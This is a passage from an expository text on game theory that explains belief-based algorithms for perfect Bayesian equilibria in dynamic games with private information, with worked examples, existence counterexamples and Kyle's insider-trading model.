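The backward pass solves the second market before the first, so we do not yet know how often a weak incumbent will fight in the first market. Depending on that frequency, a fight could leave the second entrant's belief anywhere from 0.2 to 1. To compare the candidates for the first market, we need to know what the second entrant would do at each of these beliefs. In equilibrium, the belief is either 0.5 or 0 when the second market opens, but we learn this only after solving the first market.

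In games with strategy-independent beliefs, we could list the possible beliefs in advance. Here the list depends on the solution.

A perfect Bayesian equilibrium must also specify optimal play after actions that nobody expects. The second formula for F gives the beliefs after those actions, and the table must contain a solution for those beliefs too.

Most of the table is unnecessary. If two players each choose between two actions, there are only four possible public histories after the first period, and so at most four public beliefs at the start of the second. Vasal and colleagues note that θ can be anything at a belief that no history leads to without affecting the equilibrium. The method's computation grows only in proportion to the number of periods, whereas the number of histories grows exponentially. But each period contains infinitely many beliefs, so a computer usually has to approximate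 them with a grid.

### The forward pass

The forward pass involves no optimisation. It starts with the prior and looks up the partial strategies for the first period in the table. For each combination of actions the players might take, it applies F to the prior, those partial strategies and the actions to get the next public belief. It then looks up the partial strategies for that belief and repeats this process until the last period.

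If μ(h) is the public belief after history h, the two rules are

- after history h, a player of type x follows θₜ[μ(h)](·|x)
- if the players then take actions a, the belief becomes F(μ(h), θₜ[μ(h)], a).

Both rules use the same partial strategy, so the beliefs are automatically consistent with the strategies. The forward pass covers unexpected actions as well as expected ones, which gives a belief and a plan for every history.

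### The second period of the public-good game

The two-period public-good game introduced earlier illustrates both passes. Each player gets 1 in any period in which at least one of them contributes. A player's cost of contributing is 1.2 with probability 0.1 and 0.2 otherwise, and it is the same in both periods.

The public belief consists of two numbers, π₁ and π₂, the probabilities that player 1 and player 2 are high-cost. In the second period, as we saw, a high-cost player never contributes, and a low-cost player does so if the other will contribute with a probability below 0.8. This gives a solution for every pair of beliefs:

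| π₁ | π₂ | Probability that a low-cost player 1 contributes | Probability that a low-cost player 2 contributes | Payoff to a low-cost player 1 | Payoff to a high-cost player 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | Below 0.2 | 0.8/(1 − π₁) | 0.8/(1 − π₂) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Below 0.2 | Above 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Above 0.2 | Below 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 1 − π₂ | 1 − π₂ |
| Above 0.2 | Above 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 − π₂ |

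Player 2's payoffs follow by swapping the players. When both beliefs are below 0.2, there are two other solutions, and in each only one player contributes if low-cost. The table θ holds only one solution at each belief, and Vasal and colleagues choose the one in which both players randomise. Another choice could lead to different behaviour in the first period.

A reputation for high costs can be valuable in this game. If player 1 is probably high-cost and player 2 probably is not, a low-cost player 2 contributes and player 1 benefits without contributing.

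### An equilibrium in which one player contributes first

In the equilibrium described earlier, player 1 never contributes in the first period, and player 2 contributes if its cost is low. Vasal and colleagues found this equilibrium numerically and then verified it.

To check it for every type, we first need the beliefs. Player 1 is supposed to abstain whatever their cost, so abstaining leaves π₁ at 0.1. A contribution by player 1 would be unexpected, and the second formula for F leaves π₁ at 0.1 in that case too. Player 2's choice reveals their cost, so π₂ becomes 0 if they contribute and 1 if they abstain.

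The second period therefore starts from one of two pairs of beliefs. If player 2 contributed, the pair is (0.1, 0), in the first row of the table. A low-cost player 1 then contributes with probability 0.89 and player 2 with probability 0.8. If player 2 did not contribute, the pair is (0.1, 1), in the second row, and only a low-cost player 1 contributes.

We can now compare each type's two options in the first period. Each sum below gives the first-period payoff and then the second-period payoff.

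| Player | Contributes in the first period | Does not contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Low-cost player 1 | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7 |
| High-cost player 1 | −0.2 + 0.72 = 0.52 | 0.9 + 0.72 = 1.62 |
| Low-cost player 2 | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 |
| High-cost player 2 | −0.2 + 0.8 = 0.6 | 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 |

A low-cost player 1 who abstains gets 1 in the first period whenever player 2 is low-cost, which has probability 0.9. In the second period this player expects 0.8 either way. (The 0.72 for a high-cost player 1 is a 0.9 chance of being in the first row, where that type gets 0.8.)

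A low-cost player 2 could pretend to be high-cost by not contributing in the first period. Player 1 would then contribute in the second period if low-cost, and player 2's payoff in that period would be 0.9 instead of 0.8. But player 2 would give up a first-period payoff of 0.8, because player 1 does not contribute in that period. A high-cost player 2 who contributed would lose 0.2 in the first period and also the reputation that adds 0.1 to the second-period payoff.

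All four types choose what the equilibrium prescribes. By symmetry, there is another equilibrium with the players' roles reversed.

The equilibrium depends on the formula for unexpected actions. Suppose everyone took a first-period contribution by player 1 as proof that player 1 was high-cost. After such a contribution, a low-cost player 1 would get 1 in the second period if player 2 had also contributed, and 0.8 otherwise. Contributing would then be worth

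0.8 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 1.78,

which is more than the 1.7 from abstaining, so the equilibrium would break down. It is an odd belief, since high-cost players have less reason to contribute, but Bayes' rule does not exclude it.

### The symmetric equilibrium

The game also has an equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy. In the first period, high-cost players do not contribute, and low-cost players contribute with some probability p. We can find p by guessing which rows of the second-period table will apply, solving, and checking the guess.

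A player who contributes reveals a low cost. Suppose the belief that a player has a high cost rises above 0.2 when that player does not contribute. A low-cost player who contributes in the first period then gets 0.8 in each period, whatever the other player does. A low-cost player who does not contribute gets 1 in each period if the other does, because the other has revealed a low cost and will contribute again. If neither contributes in the first period, a low-cost player gets 0 in that period and 0.8 in the second.

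Let c be the overall probability that the other player contributes. A low-cost player is willing to randomise only if the two options are equally good:

1.6 = 2c + 0.8(1 − c).

This gives c = 2/3. Since only low-cost players contribute, and 90 percent of players are low-cost, p = (2/3)/0.9, or about 0.741.

By Bayes' rule, the probability that a player who did not contribute is high-cost is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.259) = 0.3.

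This is above 0.2, so the guess was right. High-cost players also have no reason to change, since they expect about 1.57 from abstaining and 0.33 from contributing.

Vasal and colleagues' formula for this belief appears to contain a misprint, because it gives about 0.13 instead of 0.3. At 0.13, every first-period outcome would lead to the first row of the table, so a low-cost player would always get 0.8 in the second period. Contributing in the first period would then yield 0.8 and abstaining only 0.67, so low-cost players would not be willing to randomise.

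If there were only one period, low-cost players in the symmetric equilibrium would contribute with probability 0.889. In the first of two periods they contribute less often, because abstaining makes them look more like high-cost players and may let them benefit later without contributing.

Vasal and colleagues also solved a version with infinitely many rounds, in which players value next round's payoff at 95 percent of the same payoff now. High-cost players contribute at some beliefs in this version because doing so helps the players coordinate, even though each contribution costs them 0.2 more than its immediate benefit. In simulations from almost all initial beliefs, the players learned each other's costs within a few rounds. Low-cost players earned between 0.865 and 0.894 per round. Two low-cost players could get 0.9 each if they took turns perfectly, and at most 0.81 if each contributed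 at random without coordinating.

### Why no deviation is profitable

Vasal and colleagues prove that the strategies and beliefs from the two passes always form a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. The stage equation compares only changes in a single period, but a deviating player may use the whole history, so the proof has to show that a player who cannot gain by changing one decision cannot gain by changing several.

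This is the *one-shot-deviation principle*. Ray, in *More on The One-Shot Deviation Principle*, traces it to David Blackwell's 1965 work on dynamic programming. Once we fix the other players' strategies, the remaining player has an ordinary maximisation problem, so we only need to state the principle for one person's decision tree.

When players have private information, the principle also needs a condition on beliefs. Suppose an investor can buy a share that is equally likely to be good or bad. After buying, the investor can either sell it at once for a loss of 0.5 or keep it, which brings a gain of 3 if it is good and a loss of 1 if it is bad. Buying and keeping is worth 1 on average, and not buying is worth 0.

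Now suppose the investor does not buy the share, but if they did, they would believe it was good with probability only 0.1 and sell it. At that belief, keeping the share is worth −0.6, so selling is optimal. Buying and then selling would lose 0.5, so not buying is optimal too. Neither decision looks wrong on its own, although changing both would gain 1. The test fails because the investor's belief drops from 0.5 to 0.1 for no reason. If buying a share reveals nothing about it, the belief should still be 0.5 afterwards, and then selling is a mistake.

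In *The One-Shot-Deviation Principle for Sequential Rationality*, Hendon, Jacobsen and Sloth (1996) extended the principle to games of this kind, showing that it holds whenever beliefs satisfy a fairly weak condition called pre-consistency. *A Note on the One-Deviation Property in Extensive Form Games* (2002) weakened the condition further, to *updating consistency*. It also proved that if beliefs violate this condition, the principle fails for some payoffs, because a player can gain only by changing several decisions.

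The beliefs that F produces meet this need because a player's own deviation does not change what that player learns about the others. In the formula for the probability of the others' types, the player's own action probability is a factor in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. The player's expected payoff from the next period on therefore depends on the action they took, not on the strategy that led them to take it.

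The proof then applies the earlier argument, checking one period at a time from the last period backward. A player who deviates in period t, and perhaps also later, can expect at most Vₜ₊₁ afterwards. By the stage equation, no action followed by Vₜ₊₁ is worth more than Vₜ, which the player gets by following the equilibrium.

In the first equilibrium of the public-good game, for instance, we already know from the backward pass that a low-cost player 2 who abstains in the first period can get at most 0.9 in the second, whatever they do then. Every plan that begins with abstaining is therefore worth at most 0.9, compared with 1.6 from the equilibrium strategy, so we do not have to examine these plans one by one.

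### Every belief-based equilibrium solves the same equations

Vasal and colleagues also prove the converse. In any belief-based equilibrium that uses the same F, including its formula for unexpected actions, the partial strategies satisfy the stage equation at every belief that some public history leads to, and the forward pass then reproduces the equilibrium.

If the stage equation failed at one of these beliefs, there would be a latest period in which it failed. Some type of some player could then do better by changing its action probabilities in that period alone and returning to the equilibrium strategy afterward. This contradicts the definition of equilibrium, which allows no profitable deviation.

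Finding every belief-based equilibrium may still require many runs of the algorithm, because each choice among several solutions to the stage equation at a belief gives a different value function for the period before. The public-good game has several solutions when both players are probably low-cost.

The converse also does not cover beliefs that no history leads to. An equilibrium could exist even though the stage equation has no solution at one of those beliefs, in which case a backward pass that had to solve the equation at every belief would fail. The theorem does not extend to equilibria in which play depends on the history in other ways, such as those that Kreps and Wilson describe for incumbents who gain less from deterrence.

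### Noisy public information and a separate update rule

The algorithm of Ouyang and colleagues also works backward over beliefs, but it treats the update rule as a separate unknown. At each belief, it looks for an update rule and an equilibrium of a one-period game that are consistent with each other. Ouyang and colleagues note that each step is as hard as finding a perfect Bayesian equilibrium of a two-stage game.

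The model allows a public state and noisy public observations of each player's type. In the paper's example, two devices share a communication channel, and each can store one data packet. A transmission succeeds only if the other device is silent. A new packet arrives at each device with probability 0.5 per period, and the device loses it if its storage is still full.

Suppose the public belief that a device has a packet is 0.5, and a device with a packet transmits half the time. If the device is silent, Bayes' rule lowers the belief to 1/3. The possible arrival of a new packet then raises it to 2/3. If both devices transmit, their packets collide and stay where they are, so everyone knows that both devices still have one.

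Ouyang and colleagues also treat unexpected actions differently. Alongside the public belief, their players track a *signalling-free belief*, which they calculate from the public observations and the way types change, without inferring anything from why a player chose an action. After an unexpected action, the new public belief can be any belief that gives zero probability to the types ruled out by the signalling-free belief. One simple option is the signalling-free belief itself.

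The difference between the simple option and Vasal and colleagues' formula would matter in a longer public-good game. Suppose a player has revealed a low cost, so the public belief is 0, and then takes an action that no low-cost player was supposed to take. Their formula keeps the belief at 0. The simple option returns it to the prior of 0.1, so the player regains some chance of passing for high-cost.

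### Dependent types

Both algorithms rely on independent types. When types are related, a player's own information affects what they believe about others, so their beliefs become private too. Player 1 then has to estimate what player 2 believes, player 2 has to estimate player 1's estimate, and so on, apparently without end.

Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos show that this sequence stops early in their model, in which players privately receive noisy signals about a hidden fact, such as the quality of a project. It stops because the signals are independent once we know the fact and the players' past actions, which are public.

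For example, suppose a project is good or bad with equal probability, and each of two players receives one signal, which is right 80 percent of the time. A player believes the project is good with probability 0.8 after a good signal and 0.2 after a bad one. Everyone can work out how likely each of these private beliefs is if the project is good and if it is bad. These conditional probabilities make up the public belief in this model.

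A player with a good signal can then calculate the chance that the other also got one:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

The first product covers the case where the project is good, and the second covers the case where it is bad. The calculation uses only the player's private belief about the project and the public probabilities, so anyone who knew that belief could repeat the calculation. The player's estimate of the other's belief therefore adds no new private information, and the other player does not need to estimate it separately.

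A player's private belief about the fact therefore replaces the type, and the rest of the method carries over. The backward pass solves a stage equation for every public belief and every private belief, and the public update again uses all players' conjectured strategies.

The public belief is now a distribution over distributions, which is hard to handle in general. Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos obtain a simpler version when the hidden fact and the noise are normally distributed and payoffs are quadratic. An equilibrium then exists in which each player's action is a linear function of that player's estimate of the fact. Each player's expectation of the other's estimate is also a linear function of their own estimate.

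In ordinary control problems of this kind, an engineer can calculate in advance how accurate the estimates will be. Here the accuracy depends on the strategies, because a player whose actions respond strongly to their estimate reveals more about it. The function that links one player's estimate to the other's also contains a term that depends on the actions taken. Nobody can calculate that term before the game, so the backward pass must solve for each of its possible values.

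Tavafoghi, Ouyang and Teneketzis (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Dynamic Decision Problems with Asymmetric Information Part II*, go further and allow hidden actions, imperfect observation of one's own state, and states that affect one another. Each player compresses their private information into a summary that is sufficient for making decisions, and the public belief is a distribution over these summaries and the state of the system. They assume that if one player can detect a deviation, everyone can detect it at the same time from public information alone. Without this crucial assumption, one player might know that something unexpected had happened while the others kept applying Bayes' rule as usual, and there would be no single public belief on which to base the backward pass.

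## When a solution exists

The backward pass can fail to find a perfect Bayesian equilibrium even when a game has one. It looks only for belief-based equilibria, in which players act the same way after any two public histories that lead to the same public belief. Ouyang and colleagues note that every finite dynamic game has a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, though the players must also have perfect recall, which the absent-minded driver lacks. Some of these games have no belief-based equilibrium.

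### What Kakutani's theorem requires

The theorem that Nash used for correspondences is due to Shizuo Kakutani (1941). It concerns a correspondence that assigns to each point of a set S a subset of S, and it guarantees a fixed point under three conditions:

- S is non-empty, closed, bounded and convex. (A convex set contains the whole straight line between any two of its points.)
- The subset assigned to each point is non-empty and convex.
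- The graph is closed. This means that if a sequence of points approaches q, and we pick a member of each point's subset so that these members approach b, then b belongs to the subset assigned to q.

For the stage equation, S is the set of all partial strategies for the period. These are lists of probabilities, so the first condition holds. The correspondence maps each conjecture γ̃ to the partial strategies that are optimal against it. Because a player's expected payoff is linear in the action probabilities, an optimum exists and any mixture of two optimal strategies is also optimal, so the second condition holds too.

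The third condition holds if the payoff from each action changes continuously with the conjecture. Continuity can fail because the payoff depends on the conjecture through V(F(π, γ̃, a), x), and both the update rule F and the continuation value V can be discontinuous.

### Jumps in the update rule

The update rule can jump when the conjectured probability of an action falls to zero. Suppose the incumbent in the entry game is strong with probability 0.6 instead of 0.2, and the first entrant enters anyway. Suppose also that a strong incumbent can accommodate, as in Kreps and Wilson's full model, so that the belief after an accommodation is left open. A strong incumbent's payoff is -1 if it accommodates, 0 if it fights and 2 if the entrant stays out.

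If the second entrant expects strong incumbents to always fight and weak ones to accommodate occasionally, it treats accommodation as proof of weakness and enters. After a fight, its belief that the incumbent is strong is above 0.6, so it stays out. A weak incumbent then gets 1 from fighting and 0 from accommodating, so it should always fight.

But if the second entrant expects weak incumbents always to fight, accommodation has probability zero. The formula that Vasal and colleagues use for unexpected actions leaves the belief at 0.6, so the second entrant stays out whether the incumbent fights or accommodates. A weak incumbent then gets 2 from accommodating and 1 from fighting. Its best response is to fight if the second entrant expects it to fight with any probability below 1, and to accommodate if that probability is 1, so no conjecture is correct. Conjectures in which strong incumbents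 sometimes accommodate do not produce a solution either.

If the second entrant instead treats an unexpected accommodation as proof of weakness, the belief no longer jumps, and always fighting is a solution. An algorithm that fixes the update rule in advance cannot find this solution, but the algorithm of Ouyang and colleagues can, because it treats the rule as an unknown.

### Jumps in the continuation value

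The continuation value can jump when a small change in belief changes what other players do. With the original prior of 0.2, the second market is worth 0 to a weak incumbent if the belief is below 0.5 and 2 if it is above. At exactly 0.5, it is worth 2s, where s is the probability that the indifferent second entrant stays out.

The backward pass solves the second market first. Every value of s is a solution there, and nothing in that market favours one over another. The choice nevertheless determines whether the first market has a solution:

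| Second entrant's rule at belief 0.5 | A weak incumbent's best response at ŷ below 0.25 | At ŷ = 0.25 | At ŷ above 0.25 | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always enter (s = 0) | Fight | Accommodate | Accommodate | None |
| Always stay out (s = 1) | Fight | Fight | Accommodate | None |
| Stay out half the time (s = 0.5) | Fight | Any probability of fighting | Accommodate | 0.25 |

With either of the first two rules, the graph of best responses is not closed. For example, if the second entrant always enters at 0.5, the best response is to fight at 0.24, 0.249 and 0.2499, but to accommodate at 0.25.

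Programmers often break ties in a fixed way, such as always choosing the first of two equally good actions. Here, the backward pass would then find no solution for the first market, even though the game has an equilibrium. To avoid this, the program has to keep all the second-market solutions at a belief of 0.5 and choose among them when it solves the first market.

Ouyang and colleagues found similar jumps in their example of two devices that share a channel. In the last period, suppose the first device has a packet and the second has one with probability 0.5. If the public belief that the first device has a packet is just below 2/3, both devices transmit whenever they can, and the first device's expected payoff is 0. If the belief is 2/3 or more, the second device stays silent and the first device's payoff is 1. They still found an equilibrium of this game numerically, so a jump does not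 always prevent a solution.

### Solving for every period at once

The general existence proof, which Ouyang and colleagues outline, avoids both problems. It uses a fixed-point theorem to show that a *trembling-hand equilibrium* exists. Such an equilibrium is also a sequential equilibrium, and therefore a perfect Bayesian one.

The proof first modifies the game so that every player must take every available action with at least some small probability ε, so Bayes' rule always applies. It then solves for the action probabilities at all decision points together. Expected payoffs are continuous in these probabilities, so Kakutani's theorem gives an equilibrium of the modified game. Finally, the proof lets ε shrink to zero. Since the probabilities stay between 0 and 1, some sequence of these equilibria converges, and its limit is an equilibrium of the original game.

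In the entry game with a prior of 0.6, strong incumbents would have to accommodate with probability ε. If weak incumbents also accommodated with probability ε, an accommodation would leave the belief at 0.6. The second entrant would then stay out, and weak incumbents would want to accommodate more often. If they accommodated with a probability above 1.5ε, the belief would fall below 0.5, the second entrant would enter, and weak incumbents would want to stop accommodating.

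The equilibrium is therefore at 1.5ε, where the belief is exactly 0.5. The second entrant stays out half the time after an accommodation, which makes accommodating and fighting equally good for a weak incumbent. Entrants also make small mistakes in this version, but these disappear as ε shrinks to zero. The probability that a weak incumbent fights approaches 1 in the same limit, but the belief after an accommodation remains 0.5. The proof therefore determines the belief after an unexpected action, the response to it, and the strategy together.

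This argument doesn't require players to respond in the same way to histories that lead to the same belief. Ouyang and colleagues point out that players in the resulting equilibrium may use information that affects nobody's payoff, merely to coordinate their behaviour.

### A game with no belief-based equilibrium

Tang and colleagues give a two-period, zero-sum game in which players need such information. We can describe it with a coin. Alice sees whether a fair coin shows heads or tails, and she either leaves it as it is or turns it over. Bob sees which of these she does, but not the coin, and guesses which side is now up. Alice receives the following amount from Bob:

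| Final side | Bob guesses heads | Bob guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0 | 2 |
| Tails | 1 | 0 |

Bob also gives Alice a bonus c if she leaves the coin alone. The bonus can be any amount between 0 and 1/3, and we use 0.1.

If Bob thinks the coin now shows heads with probability h, his expected loss is 2h if he guesses tails and 1 − h if he guesses heads. He therefore guesses tails when h is below 1/3 and heads when it is above, and he is indifferent when h is exactly 1/3.

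Alice's strategy consists of two numbers, the probability that she turns over a coin showing tails and the probability that she leaves one showing heads. Both are probabilities of ending with heads. In a zero-sum game, Alice's equilibrium strategies are the ones that give her the most when Bob responds as well as he can. Her payoff against Bob's best response is a piecewise linear function of the two numbers, so we can find the maximum by checking the corners of the pieces:

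| Probability of turning tails over | Probability of leaving heads | Alice's payoff if Bob responds optimally |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 0.525 |
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.575 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.717 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 |

The highest value occurs only at (1/3, 1/3), so Alice uses this strategy in every equilibrium.

By Bayes' rule, the probability of heads after Alice turns the coin over is

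(1/3) / (1/3 + 2/3) = 1/3,

because she turns over a third of the coins that show tails and two thirds of those that show heads. After she leaves the coin alone, the calculation has the same numbers and gives the same answer. Bob's belief is therefore 1/3 in both cases, and any guess is a best response.

However, Alice must be willing to randomise whichever side she sees. Let t be the probability that Bob guesses tails after she turns the coin over, and l the probability that he guesses tails after she leaves it. Alice is indifferent between her two actions if

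- 2t = 0.1 + (1 − l), when the coin starts as tails
- 0.1 + 2l = 1 − t, when it starts as heads.

The only solution is t = 0.433 and l = 0.233. For a general bonus c, Bob guesses tails with probability 1/3 + c after a turn and 1/3 − c otherwise. This is the game's only equilibrium, and it is perfect Bayesian because both of Alice's actions occur with positive probability and Bob's responses are optimal.

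In a belief-based equilibrium, Bob would have to use the same probability in both cases, because his belief is the same. But Alice is indifferent after seeing tails only if that probability is 0.367, and after seeing heads only if it is 0.3. It can't be both, so the game has no belief-based equilibrium.

In the entry game, only weak incumbents had to be indifferent, and the backward pass could set s to make them so. Here Alice has to be indifferent in two situations, but the backward pass can set only one number. It fails for any positive bonus c, however small, because the two requirements then differ.

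### The conjecture and the attempted proof

Ouyang and colleagues conjectured in 2015 that every game in their model has a belief-based equilibrium. They noted that this would follow if every such game had a perfect Bayesian equilibrium in which each player acts the same way after public histories that lead to the same belief. They could not prove that such an equilibrium always exists, because the standard fixed-point argument fails when the continuation value jumps. Vasal and colleagues also left the general question open.

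*Existence of structured perfect Bayesian equilibrium in dynamic games of asymmetric information* (Vasal, 2020) offered a proof that such an equilibrium always exists and that the stage equation has a solution at every belief. *Dynamic Games among Teams with Delayed Intra-Team Information Sharing* (Tang, Tavafoghi and colleagues, 2021) disproved the conjecture with a three-period version of the coin game. Tang and colleagues explain that when the past is summarised by a belief, Bob can still respond optimally, but he cannot choose among his optimal responses in the way that keeps Alice willing to randomise.

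Nobody moves in the second of the three periods. This idle period is needed because the summaries in this model contain the most recent actions as well as beliefs. In the two-period game, Bob could use those actions to distinguish a turn from a leave. After an idle period, Alice's choice is no longer recent enough to appear in the summary. If the summary includes older actions, we can add more idle periods, so remembering a fixed number of recent actions does not guarantee an equilibrium either.

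The signalling-free belief that Ouyang and colleagues add to the public belief does not help Bob, because it assumes that Alice's choice reveals nothing about what she saw. A fair coin is equally likely to show heads whether or not someone turns it over, so this belief is one half in both cases.

Tang, Tavafoghi and colleagues also mention an earlier example by Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole, in which a similar kind of equilibrium does not exist and irrelevant information again plays an essential role. Maskin and Tirole proposed using limits of approximate equilibria instead.

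### Where the proof fails

The coin game satisfies the assumptions of Vasal's theorem, so the proof must contain an error. The proof starts like the general existence proof, by requiring every action to have at least a small probability. It then applies a generalisation of Kakutani's theorem to belief-based strategies only. This requires the set of belief-based strategies to be closed and convex.

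To show that the set of belief-based strategies is closed, Vasal takes two public histories and considers the set of strategies that lead to the same beliefs after both, and the set under which players act the same way after both. Both sets are closed. But a strategy is belief-based if it leads to different beliefs after the two histories or if players act the same way after both. The strategies that lead to different beliefs do not form a closed set, because different beliefs can become equal in the limit.

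In the coin game, belief-based strategies can have a limit that is not belief-based. Suppose Bob guesses tails with probability 0.433 after a turn and 0.233 after a leave, while Alice turns over tails with probability 1/3 + δ and leaves heads with probability 1/3. If δ is 0.01, Bob's belief is 0.340 after a turn and 0.337 after a leave. Because his beliefs differ, his responses can differ too, so these strategies are belief-based, as they are for every smaller positive δ. At δ = 0, his beliefs are equal but his responses still differ, which belief-based strategies do not allow.

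This sequence also shows that belief-based strategies can come as close to equilibrium as we like. Alice has no reason to deviate at any δ, since Bob's responses make her indifferent. At δ = 0.01, Bob could save less than 0.006 by changing his strategy, and this amount shrinks to zero as δ does. A limit of belief-based equilibria therefore need not be belief-based, so the last step of Vasal's proof, which lets the minimum probability of each action shrink to zero, would fail even if the earlier steps were correct.

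The set is not convex either, a requirement that the proof does not address. Consider two pairs of strategies and their average:

| | Alice turns tails over | Alice leaves heads | Bob's beliefs after a turn and a leave | Bob guesses tails after a turn | Bob guesses tails after a leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.364 and 0.333 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Second pair | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.333 and 0.364 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
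| Average | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 and 0.35 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The first two pairs are belief-based, but their average is not.

### Summaries that do not depend on strategies

These difficulties arise because the strategies themselves determine which histories players have to treat alike. Tang and colleagues therefore study summaries that follow a fixed rule. A summary might be the last action, or the number of times a player has fought. The strategies that use a given summary then form a closed and convex set, because each one lists the action probabilities for every value of the summary.

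A set of summaries, one for each player, is *mutually sufficient information* if each player's summary predicts that player's current payoff and next summary as well as their full information does when all the other players act on their own summaries. In finite games, there is always an equilibrium in which everyone uses only these summaries. It is a full sequential equilibrium, so no player could gain by using the rest of their information.

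Restricting players to mutually sufficient information can still eliminate some equilibria. In another example from Tang and colleagues, Alice first decides whether to take 1 from Bob. Bob then either gives her a reward of 1 or imposes a penalty of 1, and neither costs him anything. Alice's choice does not affect the remaining payoffs, so an empty summary is sufficient for Bob. In one equilibrium with this summary, Alice takes the money and Bob rewards her anyway, which gives her 2 and him −1. With full information, there is another equilibrium in which Bob rewards her only if she did not take the money, so she leaves it and gets 1, while he gets 0. With the empty summary, Bob cannot carry out this threat because he does not remember what she did.

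*Unilaterally sufficient information* is a stronger condition. A player's summary must be as useful as their full information for predicting the state and the other players' information, whatever strategies the others use. Given the summary, the rest of the player's information must also provide no information about the others' strategies. If every player's summary meets this condition, players who use only their summaries can achieve the payoffs of every sequential equilibrium. Anything else a player remembers is useful only as a private source of randomness, and the player can randomise directly instead.

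In a model close to those of Ouyang and colleagues and Vasal and colleagues, the full public history and a player's current type are together unilaterally sufficient. Players can therefore forget their own past types without losing any equilibrium payoffs. Vasal and colleagues' earlier result about payoffs did not guarantee this.

In the coin game, Bob's summary would include whether Alice turned the coin over, so the equilibrium still exists. The disadvantage is that the number of public histories grows rapidly, a problem that using beliefs was meant to avoid.

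A public belief that does not depend on strategies is a fixed summary. Together with each player's private information, it is mutually sufficient, which gives another proof that the games of Nayyar and colleagues always have an equilibrium of this type. In 2024, Tang and colleagues described it as an open problem to find a summary that depends on strategies but still guarantees an equilibrium.

The result about preserving payoffs also depends on the definition of equilibrium. Tang and colleagues show that it fails for weak PBE, which allows any belief off the equilibrium path. In their example, Bob can gain 0.2 by taking an action that makes Alice lose 1. Alice then chooses −1, 0 or +1, and Bob loses 1 if he chooses the same number. If she picks each number a third of the time, Bob expects to lose at least 1/3, which is more than the 0.2 he would gain, so he is deterred from taking the action.

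No single belief about Bob's type makes all three numbers optimal for Alice. But her own irrelevant type works like a private coin toss. Under weak PBE, she may hold one belief about Bob if the coin shows heads and another if it shows tails, and together these beliefs justify all three choices. A summary that leaves out the coin removes the threat. Fudenberg and Tirole's stricter definition of PBE rules out such beliefs.

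### Influence in one direction

Some games have an equilibrium based on beliefs because no player with private information has a reason to care what others learn from it. These include the games discussed earlier in which a player's type does not affect that player's own payoff and actions do not affect types.

Tang, Tavafoghi and colleagues identify another class by drawing a diagram of who affects whom. They draw an arrow from one player to another if the first player's type or action directly affects the second's payoff, type or public signals. Two players belong to the same group if we can follow arrows from each to the other. An equilibrium exists if every group either has only one player or contains only players whose types become public after each period. In this result, the players' summaries include the previous period's actions as well as beliefs.

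For example, suppose a firm with private costs makes investments, and traders watch those investments to decide whether to bet on the firm's profits. If the bets do not affect the firm, the arrows lead only from the firm to the traders. The firm's investments may reveal a lot, but it has no reason to hide or exaggerate anything.

In the coin game, Alice's choice affects Bob's payoff and Bob's guess affects Alice's, so the two form a group. Bob never sees the coin before he guesses. The entry game has the same circular structure yet does have a solution, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

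### Noise that removes the jumps

A little public noise can also restore a belief-based equilibrium. Suppose Alice and Bob both see a weak signal about the coin's final side before Bob guesses. The signal is normally distributed with variance 1 and a mean of 0.1 for heads and 0 for tails. As with the public signal in the entry game, Bob no longer has to randomise, and the probability that he guesses tails changes smoothly with the belief he held before seeing the signal.

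With a bonus of 0.1, there is an equilibrium in which Alice turns the coin over with probability 0.32 if it shows tails and leaves it with probability 0.36 if it shows heads. Before seeing the signal, Bob believes the coin now shows heads with probability 0.336 if she turned it over and 0.350 if she left it. So he is less likely to guess tails when she leaves it, as in the original equilibrium, but now he responds differently because his beliefs differ, which a belief-based equilibrium allows.

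## When the solution is unique and when there are many

Noise is also central to one of the best-known games with exactly one solution. *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) models a trader who knows a share's true value and wants to profit from this knowledge without revealing it.

### An informed trader

The value of the share, v, is normally distributed with mean p₀ and standard deviation σ_v. The informed trader, or insider, sees v and orders x shares, where a negative x is a sale. At the same time, noise traders order a random number of shares u, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ_u, for reasons unrelated to v. Market makers see only the total, x + u. Competition forces them to set the price equal to the share's expected value given that total. The insider's type is v, and the price is the mean of the public belief about v.

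Suppose the market makers conjecture that the insider orders β(v − p₀) shares. The number β measures how intensely the insider trades on the information. Because everything is normally distributed, the price is then p₀ + λ(x + u), with

λ = βσ_v² / (β²σ_v² + σ_u²).

An insider who orders x shares expects to pay p₀ + λx for each, and so expects a profit of (v − p₀ − λx)x. This is highest at x = (v − p₀)/(2λ), so the best reply to λ is β = 1/(2λ). Substituting the formula for λ gives

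β = (β²σ_v² + σ_u²) / (2βσ_v²),

and the only positive solution is β = σ_u/σ_v.

If σ_v = 2 and σ_u = 4, then β = 2 and λ = 0.25. When the share is worth 3 more than the market makers initially expect, the insider buys 6 shares and expects to push the price up by 1.50 and earn 1.50 per share, or 9 in total. Averaged over all values of v, the expected profit is 4.

### Why repeated best responses converge

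Repeated best responses cycled forever in the entry game, but here they converge almost at once. If the market makers start with the conjecture β = 1, the insider's best reply is 2.5. If they then conjecture β = 2.5, the next reply is 2.05, and the one after that is 2.0006.

With these numbers, each step replaces β with the average of β and 4/β, which is the classical method for finding the square root of 4. If a guess is too low, 4 divided by the guess is too high, so the root lies between the two. A guess that is off by β − 2 leads to one that is off by (β − 2)²/(2β), so small errors shrink quickly. In general, the procedure computes the square root of σ_u²/σ_v².

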